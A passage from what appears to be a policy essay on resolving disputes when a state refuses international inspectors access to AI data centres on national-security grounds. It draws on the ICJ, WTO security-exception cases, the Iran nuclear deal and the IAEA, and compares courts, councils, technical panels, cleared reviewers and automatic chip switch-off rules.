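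France won on the main point without showing the court the file. The judges relied on the investigating judge's written reasons and on what France told them about the contents. They also found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons, because its ambassador had told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply". But France kept its right to refuse, and the finding was the only remedy. The court said it could not have ordered France to hand over a redacted version because it did not know what was in the file.

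The duty to give reasons is still worth copying. As the court pointed out, even a brief explanation may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. If a government explained that inspectors would see classified screens in one hall, the requesting state could narrow its request to counting the chips there.

### Russia's explanation to the WTO

The most detailed review of a security claim comes from trade law. Article XXI, the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a World Trade Organization (WTO) member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers only actions that relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or that are taken during war or another "emergency in international relations".

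Starting in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory by road and rail. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the WTO had no power to review its security decisions. The United States, which took part as an interested third country, also argued that the matter was not for a tribunal to decide.

In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), a three-member panel rejected both arguments. It treated whether an emergency existed as a question of fact and found that one did, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict. It let Russia define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith and did not simply relabel trade interests as security. The panel then asked whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to those interests, but let Russia decide whether they were necessary.

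Russia passed the panel's test with very little explanation. Its lawyers described the emergency as a hypothetical case of unrest across a neighbor's border and said there was information Russia could not disclose. When the panel asked how close this was to reality, they pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's trade reports that mentioned Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this barely sufficient because the conflict was so well known. A state further from war would have to explain itself more precisely.

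Governments might accept such a test, since Russia satisfied it without revealing a secret. It could also expose overly broad designations. On the hypothetical campus of 100,000 chips, closing the 2,000-chip classified enclave to inspectors would plausibly protect military data. If the enclave had its own walls and network, a government would struggle much more to justify closing the other 98,000 chips.

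Negotiators should not copy the whole of Article XXI, though. Like Article 346 of the EU treaty, it has a separate and much broader paragraph on withholding information, and a government that wanted to turn inspectors away would probably rely on that paragraph instead.

### What happened when the United States lost

The panel in the Russian case noted that states had mostly used the exception in armed conflicts and acute crises. The United States had already moved away from that practice in 2018, when it cited national security to put tariffs on steel and aluminum imports, including those from allies.

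China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged U.S. tariffs on steel and aluminum at the WTO. In December 2022, after about four years, panels ruled that the tariffs broke WTO rules and did not qualify for the security exception, according to Inside Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*. The United States had cited global excess capacity for making the metals, but the panels did not accept this as an emergency in international relations.

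The Office of the US Trade Representative replied the same day that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats, and that the tariffs would stay (USTR, 2022). The United States then appealed the cases to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because Washington has blocked the appointment of new members. The appeals put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

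USTR also said that the United States had held this position clearly for over 70 years. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* calls that a self-serving reinterpretation of history, and the records the WTO panel examined in the Russian case support that criticism. In 1947 the American delegation drafting the exception was divided. Some delegates wanted each country to interpret it for itself. Others thought foreign governments would abuse that power, and one said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to include that power. The second group won the vote. An American delegate then told the other countries that the exception must not let governments disguise commercial measures as security.

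American negotiators of an AI agreement would face much the same choice, with China as the country most likely to worry them.

### Procedures that states agreed in advance

Court cases are much too slow for disputes about AI training. Djibouti's case took two years and five months, and Ukraine's took two years and seven months. In either period, the 98,000 commercial chips could complete about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations.

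The European Union has a special procedure for security disputes, which is faster in theory. Under Article 348 of its treaty, the Commission or any member state can take another member directly to the Court of Justice if it thinks that member is misusing the security exceptions. The court rules in private, which should make it easier for a government to explain itself. The Commission used an earlier version of the article in April 1994, after Greece imposed a trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia. The court refused to suspend the embargo while it considered the case. Greece lifted it in October 1995 after a diplomatic settlement, and the Commission dropped the case the next year without a final ruling.

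The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set actual deadlines. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site and Iran's explanation did not satisfy it, the agency could request access. Three periods followed:

- 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree on access or on some other way to resolve the concern;
- 7 days for the deal's Joint Commission to say what Iran had to do, by a vote of five of its eight members if they could not all agree;
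- 3 days for Iran to do it.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the eight votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The deal barred requests aimed at interfering with Iran's military activities, but it did not exempt military sites. No dispute is publicly known to have run the full 24 days, so it is unclear whether Iran would have opened a site after losing a vote.

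If Iran had refused, the other members could have taken the matter to the UN Security Council after about five more weeks of talks. Under an unusual rule in the deal, the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025 over Iran's wider breaches of the deal, and the sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese objections. The renewed sanctions did not quickly get inspectors back into the enrichment sites that Israel and the United States had bombed that June.

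Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the agency can ask for a special inspection if its information is not enough to do its job. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent, and then report the state to the Security Council.

Taking such a dispute to the IAEA's board and the Security Council may achieve little, as North Korea's case shows. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. On February 9, 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear program. The board looked at American satellite photographs in a closed meeting and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea instead announced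 it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council on April 1, and in May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The board had good evidence and acted within two months, but it still could not get inspectors in. Referral to the Security Council would achieve even less against the United States or China, since either can veto any action the Council proposes.

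### A designation made the day after a request

A hypothetical dispute shows how these models might work for AI. On Monday, a member of the agreement asks to inspect the 100,000-chip campus because its power use suggests a large undeclared training run. On Tuesday, the government designates the whole campus as security-sensitive. Its 2,000-chip enclave does hold military secrets. The agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and the commercial chips could reach that limit in about 29 days.

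A political council with the Iran deal's deadlines would get inspectors in 24 days after the request, if the government complied. By then the commercial chips could have done about 80% of a banned run, and a run started six days before the request would be finished. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a quicker process. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the council then called for an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site. But both the accused state and the accuser must approve the inspectors, so the accused state could stall by rejecting names unless it had accepted a list beforehand.

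The council's members would consider their alliances and trade as well as the evidence. Many would hesitate to vote against the United States or China, however suspicious the campus looked. Making inspection the default would help. The chemical weapons treaty does this by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection.

A technical panel would be less exposed to this pressure. Its engineers could compare the campus's power use, network traffic and chip records with what the government had declared. They could not tell whether the military secret was genuine, but they could judge whether protecting the enclave required closing the rest of the campus to inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also point out that international weapons inspectors earn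 about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The panel might therefore struggle to hire people who could recognize a well-disguised training run.

Only a neutral reviewer with access to the secret evidence could directly check the government's reason for the designation. This might be someone from a third country whom both sides trusted. The reviewer would read the justification, visit the enclave, and report only whether the designation was valid and how much of the campus it needed to cover. US security clearances take a long time to get and normally go only to citizens, so the agreement would need special clearance rules and a list of reviewers approved before any dispute began.

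The government might still withhold important documents from the reviewer. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case, decided in 1949, over British warships that had struck mines off Albania. Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to produce orders the court had requested, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. An AI agreement could instead provide that a designation lapses if the government withholds documents the reviewer requests.

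The agreement could also work without a judge. Suppose that each country may have 5,000 closed chips, as in the earlier example, and that the operator must switch off any closed chips above that number. The enclave fits within the allowance, but the whole campus has twenty times that many chips. The government could immediately reduce the designation to the enclave, or it could keep the campus closed and switch off at least 95,000 chips. Nobody would need to decide whether the government was being honest. Other countries could also check from outside whether the chips were off, because the campus would then draw far less power.

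The times below assume that the government cooperates until the decision. Those for the technical panel and the reviewer are guesses.

| Who decides | Time needed | Evidence needed | If the government still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International court | Two to three years | Written reasons and a plausible link to security | The court declares a breach |
| Political council | One to four weeks | Enough to persuade a majority of governments | The council calls for sanctions |
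| Technical panel | About a week, if monitors already supply data | Power, network and chip records | The panel reports its findings to all members |
| Cleared reviewer | About two weeks, if approved in advance | The secret justification and a visit | The designation lapses, but the gate may stay shut |
| Nobody; the consequences are automatic | About a day | The number of closed chips | Other members may suspend some of their own duties |

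Delay does much less harm if the chips are off in the meantime, so the switch-off rule could usefully be combined with any of the others. But the rule would be expensive for an innocent operator. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 98,000 idle for 24 days would cost about $113 million. A rival might therefore request inspections just to disrupt a competitor's work. The agreement could reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests, or by letting the chips run if the operator accepted temporary meters that could rule out a large training run.

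### Triggers that need no accuser

All of this requires a government willing to make the request, and governments may not want to accuse the United States or China. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid this problem. They would rely on a global network that continuously collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as measurements that operators volunteer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set the triggers.

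That choice matters because even a very accurate trigger would produce many false alarms. If a country had 500 monitored sites and each weekly check of a site had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 26 false alarms a year, more than the annotated draft treaty's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections. It would probably be better for an alarm to lead first to a request for an explanation or a closer look at the site's records, and to a visit only if doubt remained.

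A government could also prevent a trigger from activating by withholding data, since it controls the electricity records and much of the other information. Missing data would therefore have to activate the trigger too. A trigger settles only who requests an inspection. The government could still refuse entry, so refusal would need to carry an automatic consequence.

### How should other countries respond to a refusal?

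The agreement could allow other members to suspend some of their own duties if a state kept refusing. It would need to state this right clearly, as the later disputes over the metal tariffs show. China and Turkey answered the American tariffs with their own, and the United States challenged both at the WTO. USTR welcomed a panel's rejection of China's argument that WTO rules allowed it to "rebalance" the trade. It also welcomed the ruling in the Turkish case (USTR 2023). The United States thus used the WTO to challenge the retaliation while denying that the WTO could review the security measures that had provoked it.

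Suspending obligations in response to a violation is riskier under an AI agreement than under a trade agreement. If the other members responded to a campus being closed to inspectors by dropping their own training limits, they would cause the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. A narrower right would let each member close as many chips to inspectors as the first state had, for as long as that state kept its chips closed. This would put some pressure on the United States or China, since each wants to see inside the other's data centers. It would not help a country with few chips, which might instead want the right to withhold chipmaking equipment or materials.

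The annotated draft treaty goes much further. Its council could require a violator to give up AI hardware, and as a last resort, members could sabotage or attack the violator's data centers. That threat would be either not credible or extremely dangerous if the violator had nuclear weapons.

### Would a great power accept a binding ruling?

Many people doubt that any great power would let outsiders overrule it on security, and the record mostly supports them. The United States took no part in the main hearings of the Nicaragua case and later vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply. China boycotted the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling. Russia accepted the WTO's 2019 decision, but that decision was in its favor.

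Great powers do sometimes give way when refusing has definite consequences. In 2002 the United States imposed an earlier set of steel tariffs without citing security grounds. It lost at the WTO in November 2003, and the EU was about to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports. President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling. Security claims are harder to bargain over, and an AI lead may be worth far more than steel. But the case suggests that a lawful response known in advance can matter more than the ruling.

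A great power would therefore give up less under an agreement with automatic consequences than under one with a court. Its government would keep the final say over inspectors' access to facilities and would accept only that other members could respond in ways it had agreed to beforehand. It might still refuse to sign, because in 2022 the United States wanted to be free of any outside judgment of its own security measures, and an agreed penalty is a milder form of the same constraint.

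The American delegates who voted for a narrower exception in 1947 were thinking mainly about how other countries would use a broad one. The same reasoning could persuade the United States or China to accept automatic consequences, because without them neither would have an agreed response if the other closed a campus the day after an inspection request.
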